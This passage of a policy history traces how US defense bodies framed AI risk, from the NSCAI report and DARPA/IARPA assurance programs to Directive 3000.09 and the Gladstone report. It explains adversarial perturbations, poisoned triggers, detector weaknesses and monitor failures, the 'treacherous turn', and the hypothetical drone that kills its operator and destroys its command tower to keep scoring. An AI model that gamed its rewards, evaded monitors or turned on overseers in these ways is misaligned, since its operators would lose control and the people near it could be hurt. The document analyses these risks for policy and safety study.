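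NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, argued for urgency on the grounds that a machine able to perceive, judge and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. Early movers would keep that advantage, the commissioners said, because advances in AI build on one another. The draft had described one way this happens. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts still more users, until a few firms dominate. If those firms were Chinese, Beijing could harvest data abroad and gain leverage over other countries. In war, the commissioners expected cyberattacks, drone swarms and missiles to arrive too fast for people to handle alone, and they called defending against them without AI "an invitation to disaster."

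They also thought that within ten years China could overtake the United States and the American military could lose its technical edge. Schmidt and Work addressed the objection that nobody yet knew enough to make such large decisions. They cited Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and have often lost that room by the time they know more.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The argument about machine speed has a precedent in air defense, although the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show the danger of crews deferring to a fast machine. The loop of users and data fits search engines and online shops much better than weapons, because armies don't collect data from customers. The commissioners' draft supported its claim that China was already an equal in some areas of AI by citing an article that Schmidt had co-written.

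Defense One (2021) reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development. It wanted civilian funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. The two targets total $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment." They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

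Transformer describes the Pentagon's part as a fivefold increase. If that refers to the $8 billion target, the starting point was about $1.6 billion. But Bloomberg Government, counting more broadly, had found $5 billion of AI-related research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget. Going from $5 billion to $8 billion is an increase of 60 percent.

The commission also wanted perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced most of the world's most advanced chips.

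### AGI and unsafe systems

In September 2020 three organizations that study AI risk (the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI) sent the commissioners *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. The groups argued that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of security policy on AI. They asked intelligence forecasters to pay particular attention to AGI because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty," and said it might arrive in "years or decades."

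In the January 2021 draft, the commissioners wrote that breakthroughs toward more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed." They expected such AI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, and said the United States "should not shy away" from trying to build it. That was a change from JASON, which had wanted only modest spending on AGI. The commissioners did not discuss in that passage whether people could control such a system.

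Elsewhere in the same chapter, they noted that forecasting AI is difficult and that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write almost like a person, but they still gave a timescale of decades. The commissioners used Kissinger's point about acting before one knows enough only to support more spending, though it would have supported some early work on controlling AGI equally well. The final published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, retains the warning about forecasting.

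The commission's staff director and Schmidt went on to found a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). When AGI began to look close, SCSP applied the commission's existing framing of AI as a race with China. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (January 2025) called the AGI competition with China "intense" and expected the next level of AGI that year.

The commissioners took unreliable systems more seriously. In the draft they called some current AI "narrow and brittle" and borrowed the basketball coach John Wooden's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry." They devoted one chapter of the final report to "justified confidence" in AI and another to autonomous weapons. Their main argument for testing was that commanders won't adopt unpredictable systems, operators won't use them and Congress won't pay for them. This gave officials who wanted speed a reason to care about testing, but only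 enough testing to make people trust a system. People can trust a system that is unreliable, as the Patriot crews did.

The commissioners judged that the Pentagon's existing reviews could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, and they opposed a global ban. Yet Scharre quotes them as finding that the methods used to test older systems were "not sufficient" for AI and that "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary. They worried more openly about unsafe systems from Russia and China, because they expected both countries to do less testing. They recommended warning both that such systems could accidentally start or widen a war, and seeking a commitment from both that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

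### What became law

NSCAI began making proposals before its final report. In *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it said it would publish proposals every quarter. It released the first set, along with draft legislative text, just after the president's budget request, while Congress was working on the next year's bills. By September 2020, both chambers had included some of its proposals in their versions of the NDAA, including proposals on training an AI workforce, and NSCAI thanked a House subcommittee for this.

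That act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report. It moved the Joint AI Center up to report to the deputy secretary of defense, as the commission had proposed, and authorized programs to support American chipmaking. As Lincoln Network's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* noted, those programs still had no money, so the commissioners asked Congress to fund them and add a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories. Congress provided the money and a 25 percent credit in 2022. That October, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The commission, among others, had recommended controls on the equipment.

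Other proposals failed. Congress did not adopt the proposal to double civilian research funding every year or create an academy to train digital experts for the government, and no president set up the technology council that the commission wanted the vice president to lead. The commission may have had as much influence through its people as through its proposals. MacroPolo (2021) reported that Matheny took three White House posts on technology and national security within weeks of the final report.

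MacroPolo also noted that the core recommendations had "only tangential ties to US policy toward China." More research money, more visas for foreign scientists and new chip factories are all domestic measures that many people had wanted for years. This suggests that framing AI as a race served at least partly to justify existing plans. The framing worked better for some plans than for others, as Congress paid for the factories but did not double research funding or act on the immigration proposals.

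### Danzig and Scharre on the dangers of racing

The best-known objection came before the commission first met. In 2018, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, published *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority* through CNAS. Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking superiority but denied that it was the same as security. Superiority helps deter attacks but not accidents, because accidents are not deliberate.

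Danzig argued that pursuing military technological superiority could even make accidents more likely. He reasoned that other countries soon copy new military technology, that many of them spend less on safety, and that complex systems can interact in more ways as they multiply. He predicted that the American security establishment would on a number of occasions "lose control of what it creates." He counted ordinary accidents and sabotage as loss of control, along with AI acting outside human direction, and he was writing about engineered germs as well as software.

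Danzig thought the usual reassurance, keeping "humans in the loop," offered little and declining benefit. The commissioners agreed that people could not keep up with machines, but they wanted more AI to help those people, while Danzig wanted systems designed to fail less badly and plans for the accidents that would happen anyway. Danzig also wanted Washington to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties. According to CNAS, the director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office and an IARPA program manager joined the panel that launched the report, so at least some people at the agencies that fund such research knew its argument. The three groups that wrote to the commission also quoted the report.

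Danzig conceded that nobody could reliably estimate these risks. This made his argument hard to refute, but also hard to use in budget meetings, where officials could point to the target dates in China's plan.

Scharre argued more narrowly that AI did not meet a standard definition of an arms race. That definition, by the political scientist Michael Wallace, requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 or 5 percent. The $5 billion that Bloomberg counted was about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, so doubling it in a year would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. Scharre also followed Horowitz (2018), whose *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* compared AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than with a missile. Countries may race to adopt such a technology, but there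 is no single point at which one of them wins. The commissioners had rejected the comparison with electricity as too weak, although they quoted Thomas Edison on electricity to make their point.

Scharre still thought the competition could do harm by creating a security dilemma. In international relations, this means that one state's attempt to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond, and everyone may end up worse off. Scharre feared that states would automate more and more of their operations just to keep pace with one another. Automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators there introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but rival armies have no regulator to do the same.

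The other fear was that belief in a race would lead to less testing. Scharre had argued in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that the real danger was that "the perception of a race" would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that anyone would fall behind (summarized in CNAS, 2019). His main example in 2021 was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Engineers had planned 103 tests of a condition in which the rotors lose lift, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed after entering that condition, killing 19 service members. The program manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

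This is good evidence that the Pentagon cuts tests under pressure, but the pressure came from a budget deadline, not a foreign rival. It also answers the common objection that the Pentagon is too slow to be reckless. Scharre pointed to the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years from conception to deployment. A 2019 study by the research organization RAND had found the Pentagon's methods for testing AI "nowhere close" to ensuring safety.

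The commissioners replied in their draft that delay also leads to deaths, because it leaves service members with worse equipment and passes the risk to the next generation, who may have to fight a modern opponent with old tools. Critics on the left thought this simply ramped up the competition, a view reflected in The Nation's headline, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. Scharre, by contrast, held up the commission's report as an example of how to compete while admitting the risks, despite all the talk of winning.

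### A simple model of the race

The disagreement is clearer in a simple game where two states are building the same kind of military AI. Each can be careful and test its system fully, or go fast and cut the tests short. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 90 percent of the time. But when a fast state wins, its system has a probability p of causing a disaster, which leaves each state with −200 instead of 100 or 0. The numbers are invented to show how the best choice changes with p.

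If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. A state that goes fast alone wins with probability 0.9, and its victory is worth 100 if all goes well and −200 if it doesn't:

0.9 × [100(1 − p) − 200p] = 90 − 270p

If one side goes fast and the other is careful, the careful side wins one time in ten, for an expected gain of 10, and suffers a disaster with probability 0.9p, so its expected payoff is 10 − 180p. If both go fast, a fast side is certain to win, and each side's expected payoff is 50(1 − p) − 200p = 50 − 250p.

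| A state's expected result | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 10 − 180p |
| It goes fast | 90 − 270p | 50 − 250p |

Against a careful rival, going fast is the better choice if 90 − 270p is more than 50, which means p is below 40/270, or about 0.15. Against a fast rival, it is the better choice if 50 − 250p is more than 10 − 180p, which means p is below 40/70, or about 0.57.

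So when p is below 0.15, a state does best by going fast, whatever its rival does. But at p = 0.10, two fast states can each expect 25, half of what they could expect if both were careful. Neither wants to be careful first, because a state that is careful alone can expect −8.

When p is between 0.15 and 0.57, the outcome is stable if both states are careful or if both go fast. At p = 0.30, two careful states get 50 each, and one that switches to fast gets only 9. If both go fast, they get −25 each, but one that switches to careful gets −44. With these payoffs, a state should go fast only if it thinks its rival is more than about 68 percent likely to do so. Scharre's warning matters most in this range, because officials who announce an arms race raise that estimate on both sides. Above 0.57, a state does best by being careful even if its rival goes fast.

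Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely disasters are. Someone who trusts American testing and thinks disasters are unlikely will find the commission's urgency reasonable, while someone who shares Danzig's view of complex systems will not, even if they agree with the commission about China.

The two thresholds also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. Schmidt and Work called the AI competition "a values competition" and pointed to Chinese surveillance. If defeat by an authoritarian rival is worth −100 instead of 0, the thresholds rise to about 0.30 and 0.73, and going fast makes sense at much higher risks. If a disaster is worth −1,000 instead of −200, as it might be with AGI, they fall to about 0.04 and 0.27.

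The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that both states know p and agree on it, whereas Danzig's point was that nobody knows it. It treats the careful state as perfectly safe and lets only the winner cause a disaster, although a losing state or a third country that copies the technology could cause one too. The states compete once for a single prize and cannot inspect each other's tests, make an agreement or punish violations. In practice, states can also choose how much to test, and better test ranges and methods could lower p without adding much time, which is roughly what the commissioners meant by being quick without hurrying.

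## 2016 to 2023: unreliable systems as a research program and a rulebook

The commissioners who wanted the Pentagon to move quickly without rushing were counting on better ways to test AI. DARPA had already begun funding research into such methods in 2017, and IARPA announced its own program in 2019. The two agencies' research addressed much of JASON's complaint about the missing "ilities," and the Pentagon's policy offices wrote rules to address it.

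### How a working system fails

A neural network learns from examples, and its test score holds only for inputs that resemble them. Engineers call a change in the inputs distribution shift. A common kind is covariate shift, which *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) defines as input data with a different distribution from the training data. The mix of images, p(x), changes, while the right answer for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a network trained only on desert pictures may not recognize a tank in snow, even though theortrect label is still "tank". It still gives an answer, often with high confidence.

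Even a small shift can do great damage when targets are rare. Suppose a detector scans a million objects, of which 100 are targets. It catches 99 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of everything else. That makes 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1 percent of its alarms are correct. The unit then moves to new terrain, where the false alarm rate rises to 5 percent.

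| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 1% | about 0.2% |
| Same share in a test with equal numbers of targets and other objects | 99% | 95% |

Accuracy on a balanced set of test pictures would fall slightly, from 99 to 95 percent, but an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alarm would need 417 hours instead of 84. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. On familiar terrain, using a second detector to check every alarm would nearly achieve this, leaving about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes.

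An opponent can also choose the input. Recall that a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get z. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, z rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.001 and the attacker shifts each input by 8/255 of its range, a limit that *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example from early research. A person would hardly notice the change, but z rises by about 4.7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves z by about 0.01. A real network is more complicated than one sum, but for small changes to the input it behaves enough like one for the attack to work.

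An attacker can also fool a system without access to the image file. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that someone who knows the algorithm can design a sticker that makes it mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA (2019) described a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

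Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a small yellow square, with a wrong answer. The model learns both the real task and the trigger, and it passes ordinary tests because none of the test images contains the square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on language models in which poisoned examples made up only 1 or 2 percent of the training data.

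An analyst who sees 500 false alarms for every real one will soon stop checking them. But an analyst who practiced on the balanced test set will believe alarms that are nearly all wrong, much as the Patriot crews believed theirs.

### Explanations and monitors

DARPA's Explainable AI program focused on the needs of operators. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, program manager Gunning (2017) listed questions a user should be able to ask a system, such as "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Eleven teams built systems to answer them. Some produced heat maps of the parts of an image that had most influenced the system's output, and others built simple models that imitated complicated ones.

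The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. No style of explanation suited everyone, and a plan to model mathematically how explanation works proved too ambitious. The researchers had expected to trade accuracy for clarity, but in some cases training a system to explain itself also improved its performance. Measuring whether an explanation helped was harder, because an explanation that raises a user's trust does harm if the system is wrong. Researchers therefore had to check whether people trusted the system at the right times. Research on explanation continued after the program ended in 2021. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) reviews research on just the displays that present explanations to users, and its aim was still to identify common trends in their design.

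DARPA's Assured Autonomy program sought mathematical guarantees for vehicles that steer themselves, which can't wait for a person to read an explanation. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) states that engineers could not verify or certify aircraft software with learned components using existing methods. The researchers therefore surrounded the learned component with software they could trust more. In their taxiing system, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft's nose wheel is from the runway centerline, and a controller steers accordingly. A separate monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data. If they don't, the system stops relying on the network and switches to a safe behavior.

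DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results after 18 months. In a live exercise, a small test aircraft detected an obstacle and went around it, and it stopped when something obscured its camera. A team from HRL Laboratories used computer-checked proofs of safety in an off-road military vehicle that had to tell the ground from obstacles. An undersea vehicle inspected seafloor equipment without a map of the area, much faster than it would have with step-by-step instructions. The program picked the tasks for these demonstrations, and its manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

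The monitor is the weak point. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), engineers must hold a monitor to a higher standard than the software it watches, yet many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves products of machine learning. The certification problem then moves from the network to the monitor. Also, while stopping is a safe response for an aircraft on the ground, it is not for one in flight or for a missile battery under attack. When DARPA (2022) announced a further program to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, it conceded that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive."

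### Deception and sabotage

Researchers defending networks against adversarial inputs usually built a defense against a particular attack, and attackers then tried something else. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program aimed at broader defenses and built tools for checking them. DARPA (2021) described a library of attacks and defenses for developers and a testbed called Armory, in which researchers could run a defense against many known attacks and vary the scenario.

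Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the tools were free for anyone because an adversary might attack civilian cars rather than tanks. He did not expect any one defense to be "perfect forever," but he hoped that if developers used the same tools, a new defense would spread quickly after each new attack.

By March 2024 DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and was winding the program down. GARD had made it easier to measure how vulnerable systems were to attack, and Turek told DefenseScoop that it had produced "state-of-the-art defenses," but even the best defenses did not remove the vulnerability. Rando and colleagues judge that even the "toy" problem of resisting tiny changes to an image remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. They think language models have made the problem harder, because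 an attacker can type anything, researchers have no formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and people still find the worst attacks more reliably than automated searches do.

IARPA's TrojAI program looked for hidden triggers in finished models, because agencies often acquire models whose training they can't inspect. Research teams wrote detectors, and testers ran them on sets of clean and poisoned models that the teams had never seen. The two most successful methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, so it is fast, but it works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the program's most successful approach.

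Some of the excellent scores depended on how reliably the triggers worked. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. When the testers then tried models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time, performance varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. The same change had made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. Still, a patient saboteur might accept a trigger that sometimes fails if it were more likely to pass inspection.

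The program also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a deliberate backdoor. An inspector who finds a trigger therefore can't be sure whether it came from sabotage or careless training, which matters if sabotage is referred to counterintelligence and careless training to the test office.

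In the final report, dated January 2026, Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove a trigger and be certain the model is clean. They call large language models "a security crisis" because the possible triggers include abstract ideas and the course of a conversation. The program did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, which leaves out the leading models of 2026. The program began with mislabeled pictures, but for future research they suggest a subject close to loss of control, the "treacherous turn," in which an AI system behaves well until it has an opportunity not to. Such a system would resemble a poisoned model, except that nobody would have poisoned it.

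Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying systems it could not properly check. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for a successor program, says that researchers had tested attacks on AI mostly in controlled conditions and had never demonstrated them in operational settings. As a result, it says, the security risks of AI on the battlefield were "largely unknown." Those risks could be lower as well as higher than laboratory tests suggest, since the attacks might be harder to carry out on a battlefield.

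SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and then drones. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, though an enemy could also tamper with the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a contract for the program, which was still getting under way.

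### The rulebook

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which it summed up as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023) paraphrases several of them. Personnel must use judgment and care, and the department will try to minimize unintended bias. People must be able to understand and audit how a system works. Developers must test each system for defined uses, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

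Several of these principles require capabilities that researchers were still developing. The traceable principle requires what the Explainable AI teams were trying to invent, and the reliable principle requires what Assured Autonomy had shown only in demonstrations. The governable principle comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it assumes that the off switch will work.

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. According to a Department of Defense release, the revision requires weapons using AI to be consistent with the ethical principles and keeps the old phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The text grew from 15 pages to 24, including a flowchart of the review steps for officials (Breaking Defense, 2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that a new working group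 would help organize the reviews.

The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons in the revised directive and thought it had turned a vague process into one that people could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the directive had not radically changed, and for that reason called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The two sides disagreed about whether the Pentagon should be making such weapons easier to approve at all.

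The United States took a similar approach abroad. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse the declaration commit to having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, testing systems throughout their life cycles, training operators not to defer to machines, and keeping the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapon. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The February version also included a provision on keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the November version omitted.

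### Why brittleness suited the Pentagon

The Pentagon already had test ranges, test offices and contractors used to weapons failing tests. Describing AI as brittle gave them more work, similar to what they already did. It also let every program continue, because a failed test leads to a repair and another test, whereas a treaty or a moratorium would have required some office to give up a weapon it wanted.

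Flournoy's essay shows how easily the description fits with the race frame. She urges the Pentagon to adopt "responsible AI" faster because China might otherwise take the lead, and she rejects a pause as impossible and mistaken. She also calls for stronger guardrails, more technical staff and new ways of testing, and treats testing as part of going faster. She discloses advisory work for two companies whose military AI the essay praises.

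The evidence, as well as convenience, could explain the focus on brittleness. Until about 2022, brittleness had much better evidence than the other three frames. People had died in the Patriot incidents, and anyone with a printer could try to reproduce an adversarial sticker. An official who cared only about evidence would probably have chosen the same description. But an institution persuaded by the evidence, rather than by convenience, would also have built the means to test its systems before fielding many of them. Instead, the principles and the flowchart came well before the capacity to apply them. In late 2023 Flournoy found that the Pentagon still lacked the testing processes and platforms it needed, and Bastian, speaking for DARPA, later said that nobody had a well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield.

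### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told an aerospace conference in London about a drone in a simulation. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes him at length. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles, but its human operator sometimes told it to hold fire, so "it killed the operator." When the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

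The story spread around the world within days, but the Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton said he "misspoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. It was not evidence that a military drone had turned on anyone.

The reasoning can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose there are 20 missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes six strikes. A drone that obeys scores 140, and one that kills the operator first scores 200. If the trainers deduct 50 points for the killing, the drone still scores higher by killing the operator, with 150. If they deduct 100, it scores only 100 that way, but it can destroy the tower without a penalty and score 200 again. The penalties fail because the drone still earns points for strikes that the operator would have vetoed. If only approved strikes earned points, destroying the tower would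 not raise its score.

Paul Scharre told DefenseScoop that learning systems often do surprising things, usually because they follow instructions literally or find a loophole in their scoring, not because they understand their situation and turn on whoever controls them. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it never lost. On this view, Hamilton's drone is badly specified software, and the remedy is better engineering.

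Within a few weeks, Hamilton's story about a machine that escapes human control had become an argument for the existing test process. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, said her first reaction was "this is why we test." She called the story an instance of the alignment problem and was glad that people like Hamilton worried about it. Michael Horowitz, who had helped steer the revision of Directive 3000.09, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the Pentagon because it showed officials thinking about safety before they had run a simulation.

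That reading is reasonable for a drone like this one. It could find its loophole only by trial and error, so it would have to shoot at the operator or the tower in a simulation before it did so in the world, and a tester could notice. But the scoring rule is easy to repair only because the task is so simple. People who worry about loss of control expect more general systems to have goals that nobody can write down as a list of approved strikes, and to find loopholes that their designers didn't think to simulate.

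Jack Shanahan thought the events could not have happened as Hamilton described them and said the review under Directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this." Reviewers would probably have caught this behavior if the testers had put an operator and a tower in the simulation and let the drone fire at both, but the same drone would have passed in a simulation that contained only missile sites.

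## 2022 to 2024: loss of control enters official documents

While some officials were using Hamilton's drone story to argue for testing, others had begun to treat loss of control as a risk in its own right. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks and who had just left Google, also signed it. JASON had reported in 2017 that most computer scientists considered such fears uninformed, but that claim was now much harder to defend.

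The intelligence agencies' university published a version of the argument two weeks before GPT-4 came out. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, Bailey (2023) wrote that people can't trace why a neural network made a decision, can't ensure that its behavior matches human ethical standards, and will struggle to influence systems that can do many things and interact with one another. Bailey thought the usual safeguard, a person who approves each decision or can step in, would not last once agencies had linked AI systems together.

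Bailey used honeybees to explain the second problem, alignment. Natural selection favors hives in which only the queen breeds, but some workers lay eggs anyway and protect their own offspring at the hive's expense. Training may likewise produce a network that scores well while pursuing something its programmers didn't intend. JASON had treated free will as the dividing line, but Bailey's argument didn't depend on free will, since he denied that AI systems have motives at all.

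His examples were weaker than his argument. An image generator had produced a grotesque face, and a chatbot had encouraged suicide in a controlled medical test. Both were failures of reliability, and neither system had resisted human control. The paper also carried a notice that it was one author's opinion.

### The executive order's definition

Loss of control entered a presidential order on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It appears there in a definition. According to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The drafters gave three examples:

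- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what is going on

The last clause does not specify who does the evading. It could be a model that hides its actions from its developers, or a criminal who uses a model to hide from investigators. An official who thought rogue AI was science fiction could accept the clause on the second reading. The order's statement of policy lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing risks, and groups everything else under "other national security dangers."

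The definition included even models trained to refuse dangerous requests because, as Paul Scharre explained in notes published by CNAS (2023), further training that costs a few hundred dollars can often remove such safeguards. The definition soon appeared in other official texts, including a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, on models that anyone can download.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to require reports from companies developing models that fit the definition. They had to tell the government when they were training such a model, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found, including any tests of whether it could copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single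 calculations), or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically got around 40 percent of that in training. With 10,000 such chips, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

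or about 290 days. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was roughly five times that. The limit for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests that the drafters had a specific fear and specialist advice about it. They set no separate number for evasion of human control, and it's hard to see what such a number would have measured.

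The order lasted less than fifteen months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

### The State Department's report

At least one office took an interest in AI risk before ChatGPT was released. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, began briefing officials on the subject in 2021 through their company, Gladstone AI. They recounted in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible. Late that year the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already handled risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the bureau asked for bids on a report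 to help it decide whether to handle AI risks too. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

This is the contractors' own account, but it is unusually direct evidence of how the idea of losing control of AI entered official documents. No office was responsible for AI risk until one responsible for weapons of mass destruction could treat it as a similar problem.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) used that office's language in *Defense in Depth*. They called the dangers "WMD-like" and divided them into weaponization and loss of control, which they described as an AI system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Over thirteen months, they had consulted more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading AI labs.

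They also asked experts at the labs to estimate privately the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan writes in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The report itself acknowledged that they were informal and probably biased, so they had little support to begin with. No such incident happened that year, but this does little to refute the estimates, since even a 20 percent risk leaves an 80 percent chance of no incident.

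The report proposed interim safeguards and export controls first, then criminal and civil liability and a new federal agency with licensing powers, and eventually an international agency. Companies would need permission to train models above a set level of computing power, and training above a second, higher level would be illegal. The report also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms.

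Harris and colleagues measured safety by "breakout time," a term used in nuclear diplomacy for how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they defined it as the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best existing one. Their example rules aimed for 18 months for a model like GPT-4.

Performing GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations in eighteen months (about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds) would require about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or a little over 1,000 of the chips described above. Regulators would therefore have to keep unlicensed groups from assembling more than about 1,000 leading chips, while Biden's order only asked for reports on clusters of about 100,000. If better algorithms halved the computing needed, the limit would fall to about 500. The paper acknowledged that such progress might eventually make control through chips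 impractical.

A State Department official told Egan that the report did not represent the government's views, and a White House spokesperson pointed to the executive order. Gregory Allen, who had co-written the 2017 Belfer study for IARPA's director, told TIME that Washington was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock. Its policy was to impose reporting requirements on them. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would just move open-source developers to Europe. The computer scientist David Bader found both "a lot of hype" and "a lot of real-world threats," according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

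Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone and launched a political fund for AI safety on the day the report came out. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* described the timing as strange. Jeremie Harris replied that the State Department had asked for neutral technical analysis and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

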